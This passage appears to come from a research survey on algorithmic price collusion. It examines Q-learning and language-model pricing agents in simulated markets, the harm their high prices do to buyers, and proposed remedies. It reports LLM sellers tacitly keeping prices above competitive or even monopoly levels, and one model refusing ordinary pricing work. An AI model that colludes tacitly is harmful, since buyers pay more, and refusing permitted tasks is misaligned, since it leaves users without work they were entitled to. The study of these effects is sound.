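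Under Sivachandran and Paleja's definition, harm to outsiders counts as collusion only if neither seller could gain by deviating. By that test, 1,023 of these pairs were not colluding, although buyers generally paid well above the competitive price.

### High prices where no program can threaten

Threats are impossible if a program cannot observe its rival. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, analysed such programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program is a bandit algorithm that records only its own choices and payoffs, and has no information that another player exists.

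If two such programs use the same rule, with no randomness, and start in the same state, they always make the same choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, each therefore earns 3 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so both learn that cooperating earns more. Douglas and colleagues prove that two deterministic programs of this kind always end up cooperating, which for sellers means charging the high price.

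If both programs keep making random choices at a constant rate, they never settle on the high price in the long run. If the randomness fades over time, they sometimes do, depending on how often their choices happened to coincide early on. A firm has a reason to prefer fading randomness, which can lead to high prices, because random choices that never stop keep reducing its profit. Douglas and colleagues point out that banning algorithms that react to competitors' prices, as some economists recommend, would not prevent these high prices.

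In Cho and Williams's *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), firms reach high prices even though they care only about the current round and so have no reason to fear future punishment. Each firm uses past prices to estimate two models of its rival, one in which the rival's price is constant and one in which it moves with the firm's own price. The firm weighs the two models and sets its price accordingly.

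In a simple example, two firms have no costs, and each sells 6 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price). The competitive price is 2 and the joint-profit price is 3. A firm that believes its rival's price is constant at 2 will charge 2, while a firm that believes its rival always matches its price will charge 3. Random disturbances normally affect the two firms' prices independently, but occasionally they coincide for a while, and each firm starts to believe that the other follows its price changes. Both then raise their prices, which seems to confirm the belief. Near the joint-profit price, the two prices stop moving together, the belief fades, and prices fall back towards the competitive level. This looks like a cartel that keeps breaking down in price wars, although neither firm has made or feared a threat.

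### Keeping the same rival

In most simulations, the same two programs meet throughout training. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomised whether programs kept the same rival in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. They used groups of four programs in 16 simultaneous markets, with two programs in each market. In half the runs, each program kept the same rival for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the researchers re-paired the programs at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether a program could see its rival's prices and whether it could send messages. Each program included a small language model, but a Q-learning table in effect set the prices.

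Before the main runs, the researchers registered their hypotheses, their statistical test and a frozen copy of the code, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Their main prediction held. Keeping the same rival raised the profit-based collusion index by 0.27 on average over training (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. A plain Q-learner without the language model gave the same result in 25 further sets of runs.

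Part of this effect is speed. When programs could see their rivals' prices, those with changing rivals caught up, and the gap at the end of training was a statistically uncertain 0.15. When rival prices were hidden, the gap was 0.52. It was 0.59 in longer runs of a million rounds, where programs with changing rivals ended up close to the competitive level. A program that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so retaliation cannot explain the higher prices when prices are hidden. In 80 per cent of the cases tested, permanent rivals could have gained immediately from a price cut, with no response from the other side. The researchers had not registered the comparison between hidden and visible prices in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

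They also reported buyers' surplus for four of the five sets of runs. The figures below are for markets without messages, late in training.

| | Same rival throughout | Changing rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price visible: sellers' profit | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rival's price visible: buyers' surplus | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Rival's price hidden: sellers' profit | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Rival's price hidden: buyers' surplus | 0.54 | 0.63 |

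With hidden prices, keeping the same rival moved about 0.09 of surplus from buyers to sellers and left the total unchanged. The deadweight loss expected from higher prices does not show up because programs with changing rivals often charged very different prices from each other, which also hurts buyers. In every case, buyers received less than the 0.715 they would have had under competition.

### Whether the two programs adapt to each other

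If prices are higher when a program always faces the same rival, a natural explanation is that the two programs adapt to each other's particular habits. Experiments that re-pair trained programs seem to support this. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In a similar earlier experiment, Calvano and colleagues left learning on. Extra profits fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the maximum, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds.

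But programs may do badly against any unfamiliar rival. Arslan and colleagues tested plain Q-learners that could see rival prices against programs from other runs. Those trained with a permanent rival lost 0.28 on the profit index, while those trained with changing rivals lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had no programs trained with changing rivals, so the collapse they found may also be partly due to facing an unfamiliar rival.

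With hidden prices, swapping rivals after training made almost no difference, because a fixed strategy that cannot see its rival behaves the same way against anyone. Any influence between the programs must therefore have happened during training. Arslan and colleagues tested one explanation, known as spontaneous coupling. If both programs happen to try high prices in the same round, both earn well and raise their estimates for those prices. If the same two programs keep meeting, their estimates can drift upwards together, although neither reacts to the other.

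About half of the researchers' predictions from this explanation came out in the right direction. As predicted, re-pairing had no effect when there were only two programs, since each could only meet the other again. A prediction about the similarity of the programs' tables failed. Permanent rivals developed more similar tables than programs that had never met, but when prices were hidden, programs that had never met still showed about half as much similarity. Many of the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which a program with several rivals learns to price against their average, which may be more competitive than any one regular rival.

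The experiment shows that having a permanent rival causes these learners to set higher prices, but not that mutual adaptation is the reason. When prices are hidden, the sellers cannot be rewarding or punishing their rival's moves.

### Bidders and traders

Learning buyers can hurt a seller in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two Q-learners that repeatedly bid for an item each values at 1, much as advertisers bid for space on a web page. They remember past auctions only through one running estimate per bid, so they cannot carry out threats. In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, bids in second-price auctions ended at the competitive level, just below 1, while bids in first-price auctions averaged 0.24.

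The outsider is the auctioneer, who under competition would receive 0.95, the highest bid on a list with steps of 0.05. The auctioneer therefore loses about 0.71 per auction, and the bidders gain that amount. One of them still gets the item and both value it equally, so total surplus does not change.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to find out why the formats differ. If both bidders bid 0.20 and one then tries 0.25 and wins, the loser's estimate of the value of bidding 0.20 falls, and it starts trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it gains from winning narrowly and keeps its bid low while the loser experiments. The two often end up at the same low bid again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to keep its bid low.

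Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the problem, and bids rose to competitive levels. Each program could then work out what every possible bid would have earned and correct all its estimates at once. A program that had lost at 0.30 to a bid of 0.40 would learn that 0.30 now earns nothing, and would not drift back to it. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

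In financial markets, two agents may gain together without shutting out a rival. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker, who sets how strongly trades move the price, and a trader, who chooses how much to buy or sell. Both measure their wealth as cash plus the market value of the assets they hold, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. The paper proves that simple learning rules lead them to push the price above the asset's underlying value and keep it there. Their combined cash never changes, so the gain becomes real only if someone else buys at the inflated price. The model does not include this outside buyer or measure the buyer's loss.

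### Remedies

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB, a change to the learning rule meant to stop Q-learners from learning to retaliate. Each program keeps a record of the last 500 rounds and compares the prices it set after its rival charged a low price with those it set after its rival charged a high one. The more the two sets of prices differ, the larger the penalty CURB deducts from the program's profit. Every 100 rounds, CURB also gives each program five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad follows.

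The second change is necessary because a penalty on reacting still allows both programs to always charge the high price, whatever the other does. In the standard market with two sellers, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it. Together, they brought the price almost exactly to the competitive level.

Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with two rules that an online marketplace could impose. Under price-directed prominence, the marketplace shows buyers the cheaper seller, and a dynamic version also considers past prices. They trained programs under each rule and then tested them in the ordinary market. They did not report buyers' surplus, so the last column below is calculated from their average prices and the demand formula.

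| Method | Average prices | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Price-directed prominence | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Dynamic version | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| CURB | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 | 0.71 |

With CURB, the buyers regain about 0.31 and the sellers lose about 0.21. The marketplace rules lower profits almost as much but leave buyers about 0.06 worse off than CURB does, and the collusion index barely reflects this difference. CURB also brought the index close to zero with three sellers and in a market where firms choose quantities, though both cases required a stronger penalty. It substantially reduced collusion among programs that used neural networks instead of tables.

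Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a large enough penalty removes every equilibrium that depends on punishment. By their formula, the penalty setting must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest profit possible in one round. That difference is about 1 on their scale in this market, but the largest setting they tested was 0.5, so the proof does not guarantee the low prices in their experiments.

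The method targets punishment, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt is what keeps prices high. Its success does not settle whether they are right. If the programs just never discovered that undercutting pays, the invented experiences should have helped on their own, though there may have been too few of them. CURB's penalty would have no effect on a program that cannot see its rival's prices, since such a program cannot react to them. Arslan and colleagues found the most lasting effect of a permanent rival in that setting. Re-pairing sellers might help there, but Arslan and colleagues did not test whether it would work as a remedy or what it would cost. It is also possible only where a marketplace decides who competes with whom.

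Sellers have no reason to install CURB voluntarily, because it cuts their profit by about a third. A regulator would have to require it and check the learning rule inside each program.

### From simulated to real sellers

Simulations are good at establishing causes because a researcher can train the same programs twice, change one thing, and attribute the difference to that change. The researcher can also calculate the competitive price exactly, which nobody can do for a real market. Arslan and colleagues' result on permanent rivals is strong causal evidence, although it comes from one simulated market.

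Simulations cannot show whether firms use such learners, or would train them for long enough. The two million rounds in the replication would take 228 years at one price change an hour. Even the 8,000 rounds in Arslan and colleagues' experiment would take 11 months, during which the programs would often charge real customers random prices. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the program would then face a rival it had not trained with. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test, prices between programs that had not trained together were close to competitive. A supplier that trained both firms' programs together would avoid this problem, but none of these experiments covers that case.

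The results also depend on the short price list. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time the same and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Real sellers can usually choose among far more than 15 prices, and their demand also changes over time. Experiments with Q-learners in a fixed market may therefore overstate how far prices would rise. They also provide little evidence about sellers such as language models, which start with information about price wars.

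## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can set prices from a description of the shop and its recent sales, without any training in the market. This removes the long learning period that makes Q-learners impractical. But what the model has already learned about competition and price wars may affect the prices it chooses.

### Two sellers told to maximise profit

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in place of the Q-learners. Each session lasted 300 rounds. In every round, they told each seller's copy of the model to maximise long-run profit and gave it the unit cost and a record of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. They also gave it the plans and insights it had written in the previous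 round, because the model has no memory between calls. The prompt did not mention coordination, give the demand formula or state that the rival was a program. The two copies could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 after testing five models in a market with no rival. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three sessions, and the other four never did. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refused to continue setting prices in two of its three sessions.

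The researchers then compared two versions of the instruction to explore different pricing strategies. The profit version included a direction that the model should not take actions that undermine profitability. The sales version allowed risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 sessions with each version.

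Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 under both wordings. With the sales wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the profit wording, they were higher, sometimes above the price of 1.92 that maximizes joint profit, and the sellers earned close to the highest possible profit. By the demand formula, buyers have a surplus of about 0.52 at a price of 1.69, compared with 0.72 under competition, so they lose 0.20, while the two sellers together gain 0.13.

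The sales wording includes a fact about demand that the profit wording omits, but this does not seem to explain the difference. Fish and colleagues asked models given either wording whether a lower price usually sells more, and the models answered yes every time. The wordings seem to change what the model focuses on, and a shopkeeper writing either one would have no reason to expect an effect on competition.

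High prices also appeared when demand fluctuated, when one product was better than the other, and when the sellers used different wordings. In the last case, the seller with the sales wording charged less and earned more. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level.

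### Bidders and an auctioneer

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid in repeated first-price auctions, where Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners had bid far below the item's value.

The prompt's wording also affected profits. When bidders were told that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value. These gains came out of the auctioneer's revenue, which was about 77 per cent of the value. When bidders were told that higher bids win more often, their average profit was 0.6 per cent and the auctioneer's revenue was about 99 per cent.

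After each auction, bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. That information had brought Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners back to competitive bids, but it did not have that effect on the language models given the low-payment wording.

### Fear of a price war

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the pricing models wrote. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but according to an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of those were about avoiding one.

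The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned to an early round of a saved session, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and had the model choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the insights could also have affected prices, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions. Prices under the sales wording exceeded the competitive level by 0.22, so the effect is small in comparison, but it comes from a single sentence in a single round.

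Actual retaliation was mild. If one seller cut its price by 10 cents, a rival with the profit wording charged on average about 1 cent less in the next round, and a rival with the sales wording about a fifth of a cent less. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a system of rewards and punishments that was stronger under the profit wording, which also led to higher prices.

Lee measured retaliation in the four-seller market described earlier. After the first 30 rounds, sellers run by Claude Haiku 4.5 that were newly undercut by at least a cent lowered their own price in the next round only 18 per cent of the time, and those run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 22 per cent of the time. Yet a seller that dropped its price from the joint-profit level of 2.05 to 1.50, while the other three kept theirs unchanged, would raise its profit in that round from 0.20 to 0.34.

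A big price cut might provoke a stronger response than a small one. But if retaliation is usually this weak, sellers could probably gain by undercutting, and these markets would not be collusive under Sivachandran and Paleja's definition. Q-learners that had never discovered their profitable deviations raised the same doubt. A language model may hold its price because its training text described price wars as ruinous, whether or not its rival would start one.

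### Prices above the monopoly level

Language-model sellers sometimes charge more than a monopolist would. The table below applies the demand formula to Lee's market, assuming all four sellers charge the same price.

| Price | Sellers' profit, all four together | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.33 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 2.05 (joint-profit) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.36 |
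| 2.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 2.71 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3.00 | 0.14 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

The sellers' profit peaks at a price of 2.05. If they raise the price further, they lose more from departing customers than they gain on the remaining sales. Buyers' surplus falls with every price rise, because buyers either pay more or go without. An index of 0 could therefore mean a price of 1.33 or 2.71, and buyers receive about 20 times as much surplus at 1.33 as at 2.71.

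Both kinds of market appeared in Lee's experiment. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, all four sellers kept charging 3.00, the price they had happened to open with. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, although each was earning less than half its competitive profit. The GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20 in 14 of 20 runs. Their plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices.

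### Four sellers on different models

Most experiments give every seller the same program, whereas real competitors may buy from different suppliers. Lee tested whether this matters using four inexpensive models, the three above and DeepSeek Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 11 line-ups had either all four sellers on the same model, two sellers on each of two models, or one seller on each of the four. Each line-up played 20 runs of 200 rounds, using a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit wording.

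The next table compares each line-up's last 50 rounds with the competitive benchmark. The two middle columns show the profits and buyers' surplus that Lee reports, minus that benchmark.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Change in sellers' profit (G) | Change in buyers' surplus (H) | Runs with stable prices, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | +0.35 | −0.78 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | +0.38 | −0.52 | 19 |
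| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | +0.11 | −0.16 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | +0.44 | −0.67 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | +0.16 | −0.21 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | +0.17 | −0.56 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 5 |

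Four GPT sellers and the mixture of GPT and DeepSeek have nearly the same collusion index, but buyers lose 0.73 in one market and 0.06 in the other. Four Gemini sellers have a slightly lower index than four Claude sellers, yet buyers lose 1.5 times as much. Even excluding the runs stuck at a price of 3.00, the Gemini sellers charged about 2.11 on average, compared with 1.91 for the Claude sellers. As prices rise around 2.05, the price that maximizes joint profit, profits change little but buyers' surplus keeps falling.

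Mixing models did not lower prices in general, and its effect depended on which models were present. Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until most sellers stopped adjusting. Markets with two Gemini sellers usually settled at a higher price, and the partner settled at that price too.

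Lee's evidence for individual mixtures is weak. None of the seven differences between a mixture and its component models remains significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The mixture of Gemini and GPT raised the index in one batch of ten runs and lowered it in the other. The clearest result is that a market with one seller on each model was less collusive than the average uniform market.

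The sellers who kept the price up profited less than the sellers who undercut them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59, and buyers paid for both gains. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. Economists call this price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and its followers take customers by charging slightly less. A regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would find the one that gained less, and the firm that gained more might never have raised its price.

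### Patience and information

Sellers can also differ in their instructions and in what they know about each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from the theory of threats. A seller can profit from cheating on a high price until its rival notices and retaliates. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the seller will cooperate only if it values each round, relative to the one before, by at least

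gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + ρ × loss from punishment)

The gain from cheating here is the extra profit in one round, and the loss from punishment is the profit the seller gives up in each later round. Both are 2 for the two sellers who each make 3 or 4 units. The patience threshold is one half when the rival always notices cheating, as calculated earlier, and two thirds when the rival notices half the time. No seller is patient enough when the rival never notices.

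Keppo and colleagues tested this in the two-seller market with an open reasoning model from DeepSeek that has 32 billion parameters. They prompted each seller to value the next round's profit at either 95 per cent of the present round's (patient) or nothing (myopic). In another test, both sellers were patient but only one could see the other's past prices. They ran ten sessions for each condition, and repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini using five sessions each.

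The profit and surplus figures below come from their average prices and the demand formula, assuming that both sellers charge the average.

| Model | Pair of sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both patient | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek | One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek | One cannot see the other's prices | 1.58 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
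| DeepSeek | Both myopic | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both patient | 2.31 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | One cannot see the other's prices | 2.09 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both myopic | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.13 |

With DeepSeek, differences between the sellers lowered prices, reduced the sellers' gains and returned much of the lost surplus to buyers, as the theory predicts. Buyers were still worse off than under competition.

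GPT-5-mini also charged less when the sellers differed, which Keppo and colleagues describe as weaker collusion. But its two patient sellers had priced far above 1.92, the price that maximizes joint profit, so a lower price brought them closer to it. Replacing one of them with a myopic seller raised the sellers' profit from 0.48 to 0.67, almost the maximum. The collusion index would rise from 0.14 to 0.96, even though buyers were better off. In all three conditions with a patient seller, buyers received less than the 0.33 they would have received under a monopolist.

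Average prices with patient DeepSeek sellers also depended on the number of sellers: they were 2.00 with three, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these as 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive price, but they use the two-seller benchmark of 1.47 throughout. By the demand formula, the competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent too high. Adding a fourth and fifth seller still helped buyers, but much less than the published figures suggest. Buyers did worst with three sellers, since 2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge, though the models may have chosen it because it is a round number.

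Differences in ability had little effect on the price. Keppo and colleagues paired the DeepSeek model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version. The average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, but the sellers took more than twice as long to reach it.

These averages may depend on when each session ended. Keppo and colleagues stopped a session once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee avoided such a rule because a pilot had shown that it would cut off late price changes and bias the results differently for different models.

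### What the models can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich compared two ways of running a language model in a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one takes every sale. Competition in such a market should push the price close to cost.

The first set-up, called P-R-1, closely follows Fish and colleagues. The model sets one price each round after reading the raw record, including the rival's prices. Two such sellers kept prices well above the competitive level. In the other set-up, the model reads a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and assigns probabilities to a list of prices. A program then uses those probabilities to draw the price for each round. When two of these sellers competed, their prices soon fell to the lowest on the list.

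To find the cause, the researchers returned to the market of Calvano and colleagues and changed the P-R-1 set-up one feature at a time. Prices stayed high when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw record with a summary lowered prices most, and making both changes lowered them substantially. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

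The models' notes changed in the same way. With raw records and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3 to 6 per cent did.

This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding about a seller who cannot see the other's prices. But Arslan and colleagues found that Q-learners kept prices well above the competitive level without seeing their rival's prices, as long as the rival stayed the same. The language models seem to need to see those prices more than Q-learners do, perhaps because they rely on a story about the rival.

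### Language models against other programs

Language-model sellers will also compete with simpler programs. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient DeepSeek seller with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the pair had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning, and buyers who preferred the other product paid more.

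The Munich researchers set a language model that updated every 25 rounds from summaries against four standard learning algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, the language model took 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. Towards the end, it charged less than its rival in 57 to 60 per cent of rounds. Here the rival seller lost out, while buyers gained from the lower prices. Markets of such algorithms can need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle, so this early result does not show that the language model would stay ahead.

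A simple formula reproduced this seller's behaviour well. It gives each price on the list a score:

score = recent profit at that price − penalty for recent failures − penalty for being above the price charged most often lately

The simulated seller then gradually shifts its probabilities towards the prices with the highest scores. Its final prices were off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the other formulas tested. The formula does not include how the rival learns, so the language model behaved more like a learner than a shaper in this set-up.

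P-R-1 came closer to shaping when its rival followed a simple rule. The rule raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the rule still made a sale when the language model matched its price, and then raised its price again. The model matched it from the third round on, and both sellers reached the highest price allowed in round 21 and stayed there. That price also maximizes the sellers' joint profit in this market, so the buyers lost as much as they would have to a monopolist. The researchers show a single run, but it illustrates how a seller can teach a rival to raise prices without threatening it.

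P-R-1 did much worse against algorithms that use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. One of these, coin betting, stayed one or two steps below the language model's high price and earned 71 per cent of the combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

When one language model could see its rival's prices and the other could not, high prices sometimes lasted but were less stable. The first model kept its price high, and the second learned from its own sales that it did well by pricing just below that level. The first occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Buyers still paid more than cost, although neither seller had proposed the arrangement.

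### Warnings, restrictions and enforcement

When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would collude, it replied that it would not help fix prices. Pricing sessions with GPT-4 suggest that this answer does not guarantee competitive prices, since the models in those sessions kept prices high without having to agree on anything.

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. With two patient sellers, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. By the demand formula, buyers' surplus would rise from 0.11 to 1.13, while the sellers' combined profit would be about 0.04, a tenth of what they would earn under competition. When only one seller could see the other's prices, the warning brought the price to 1.44, close to the competitive level. A firm would be unlikely to use this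 warning, since it pushed prices close to cost in most conditions. A regulator would also find it hard to check what a prompt contains.

Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues with pairs of sellers run by GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written prohibitions alone did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

The contrast may be due to the different market. Each firm chose how much to make of two products and could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. In an earlier version of this market, language models had learned to divide the products between them. A model told not to collude on prices can charge less, but a model in this market may treat specialising in the product it makes more cheaply as ordinary business.

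Specialising can even raise total surplus. Suppose each firm can make a different product at a cost of 3 per unit and the other product at 6, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units sold. If both firms make both products, each product sells at 7. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, the price rises to 7.50. For each product, the firms together gain 3.25 and the buyers lose about 2.38. The gain is larger than the loss because the lower-cost firm now makes every unit. An enforcer who looked only at total surplus would have no reason to intervene.

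Prompting models to put less weight on future profit gave mixed results. Fish and colleagues changed the sales wording to say that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Keppo and colleagues' myopic sellers did lower their prices, but their prompt gave future profit no weight, which no firm that wants to stay in business would choose.

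An outside authority can more easily enforce limits on a model's access to rivals' prices than limits on its reasoning. In Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek experiment, hiding one seller's prices from the other recovered about two thirds of buyers' losses. With GPT-5-mini, the same restriction still left buyers worse off than they would have been under a monopolist.

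## Laboratory experiments with people

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 40 students at Zhejiang University in China competed against a program that set its output by a fixed rule. Over 600 rounds, most students learned to cut their output almost to the minimum, and the simulated price rose to about 28 times its competitive level.

### A rule that makes restraint pay

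The student and the program sold the same product, which cost 10 per unit to make, and chose their quantities at the same time. The price was 120 divided by their total output, and each seller also received a flat 10 per round. Students could make anything from 0.1 to 6 units, and the program from 0.1 to 3. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 3 units, the price is 20 and each earns 40. Their joint profit is largest when each makes the minimum of 0.1, where the price is 600 and each earns 69.

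The program took the student's output from the previous round and chose its own output to satisfy

program's profit − 40 = k × (student's profit − 40)

with k set at 1.296. Whatever the student gained over the Nash profit, the program aimed to gain 1.296 times as much. The rule adapts zero-determinant strategies, the family that includes the extortion strategy Lu and colleagues' shaper learned. The table applies it to a student who makes the same amount in every round.

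| Student's output | Program's output | Price | Student's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 29 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 57 | 57.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 113 | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 562 | 65.2 | 72.7 |

If the rival always made 3 units, a student who cut output from 3 to 1 would earn 30 instead of 40. Against this program, the same cut raises the student's profit to 57, because the program also cuts its output and the price nearly triples. The student therefore does best by always producing the minimum, even though the program gets 56 per cent of their combined gain.

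The program has no model of the student. Its designers worked out in advance what a profit-seeking person would learn to do against it, much as the shaper in the proofs chose its price distribution.

Because the program reacts one round late, a student can try to exploit the delay. For a student who has been making 0.1 units a round, the best single jump is to about 1.05 units, which earns 108 in that round. The program then makes 1.16 units, and a student who goes back to 0.1 earns only 18. The two rounds average 63, less than the 65 from staying at 0.1. Jumping would earn more than staying under a rule that favored the program more. At k = 3, alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 earns 59.9 a round, against 54.3 for staying at 0.1. Zhou and colleagues chose k = 1.296 because it is the highest value at which no two-round pattern beats staying at the minimum.

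Each session lasted an hour. The students knew that their rival was a fixed computer program, and their screens showed both sides' outputs and profits for the last ten rounds. Their pay depended on their average profit and came to about 17 yuan for Nash play and 48 for full restraint.

The median student produced 2.01 units in the first 50 rounds and 0.10 in the last 200. Over those last 200 rounds, the median profit was 70.3 for the program and 64.8 for the student, compared with 40 each at the Nash equilibrium.

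Students' output varied widely, although the paper's abstract describes human rivals who "fully collude". In the second half of the experiment, the median student's average output was 0.27, but the mean across students was 0.92 and the standard deviation 1.25. With a spread that large, at least one student must still have been averaging more than two units a round, and probably several were.

Zhou and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which pairs of people played in the same market for 1,200 rounds. Those pairs began by competing harder than at the Nash equilibrium, with a median output of 4.54 each, and took about 800 rounds to learn restraint, whereas students facing the program took about 400. Late in the game, people in human pairs earned a median of 68.5. Students facing the program earned less than that, and the program earned more, which would give a firm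 a reason to use it. The two experiments had different protocols, so the difference in speed is only suggestive.

### What the buyers would have lost

The price is 120 divided by total output, so buyers spend 120 however much the sellers produce. By making less, the sellers collect the same money and lower their costs. The next table compares competition with the median outputs at the end of the experiment and with the joint maximum.

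| | Competitive | Outputs of 0.10 and 0.11 | Joint maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 6 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Price | 20 | 571 | 600 |
| Buyers' spending | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Cost of production | 60 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Change in sellers' profit (G) | – | +58 | +58 |
| Change in buyers' surplus (H) | – | −402 | −408 |
| Change in total surplus | – | −344 | −350 |

At the joint maximum, buyers pay the same 120 for a thirtieth of the goods. Their loss is the value to them of the 5.8 units that the sellers no longer make, which is the area under the demand curve between 0.2 and 6 units:

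∫ from 0.2 to 6 of (120/q) dq = 120 × ln(30) ≈ 408

The buyers thus lose seven times what the sellers gain, compared with three and a half times in the market with two sellers making 3 or 4 units.

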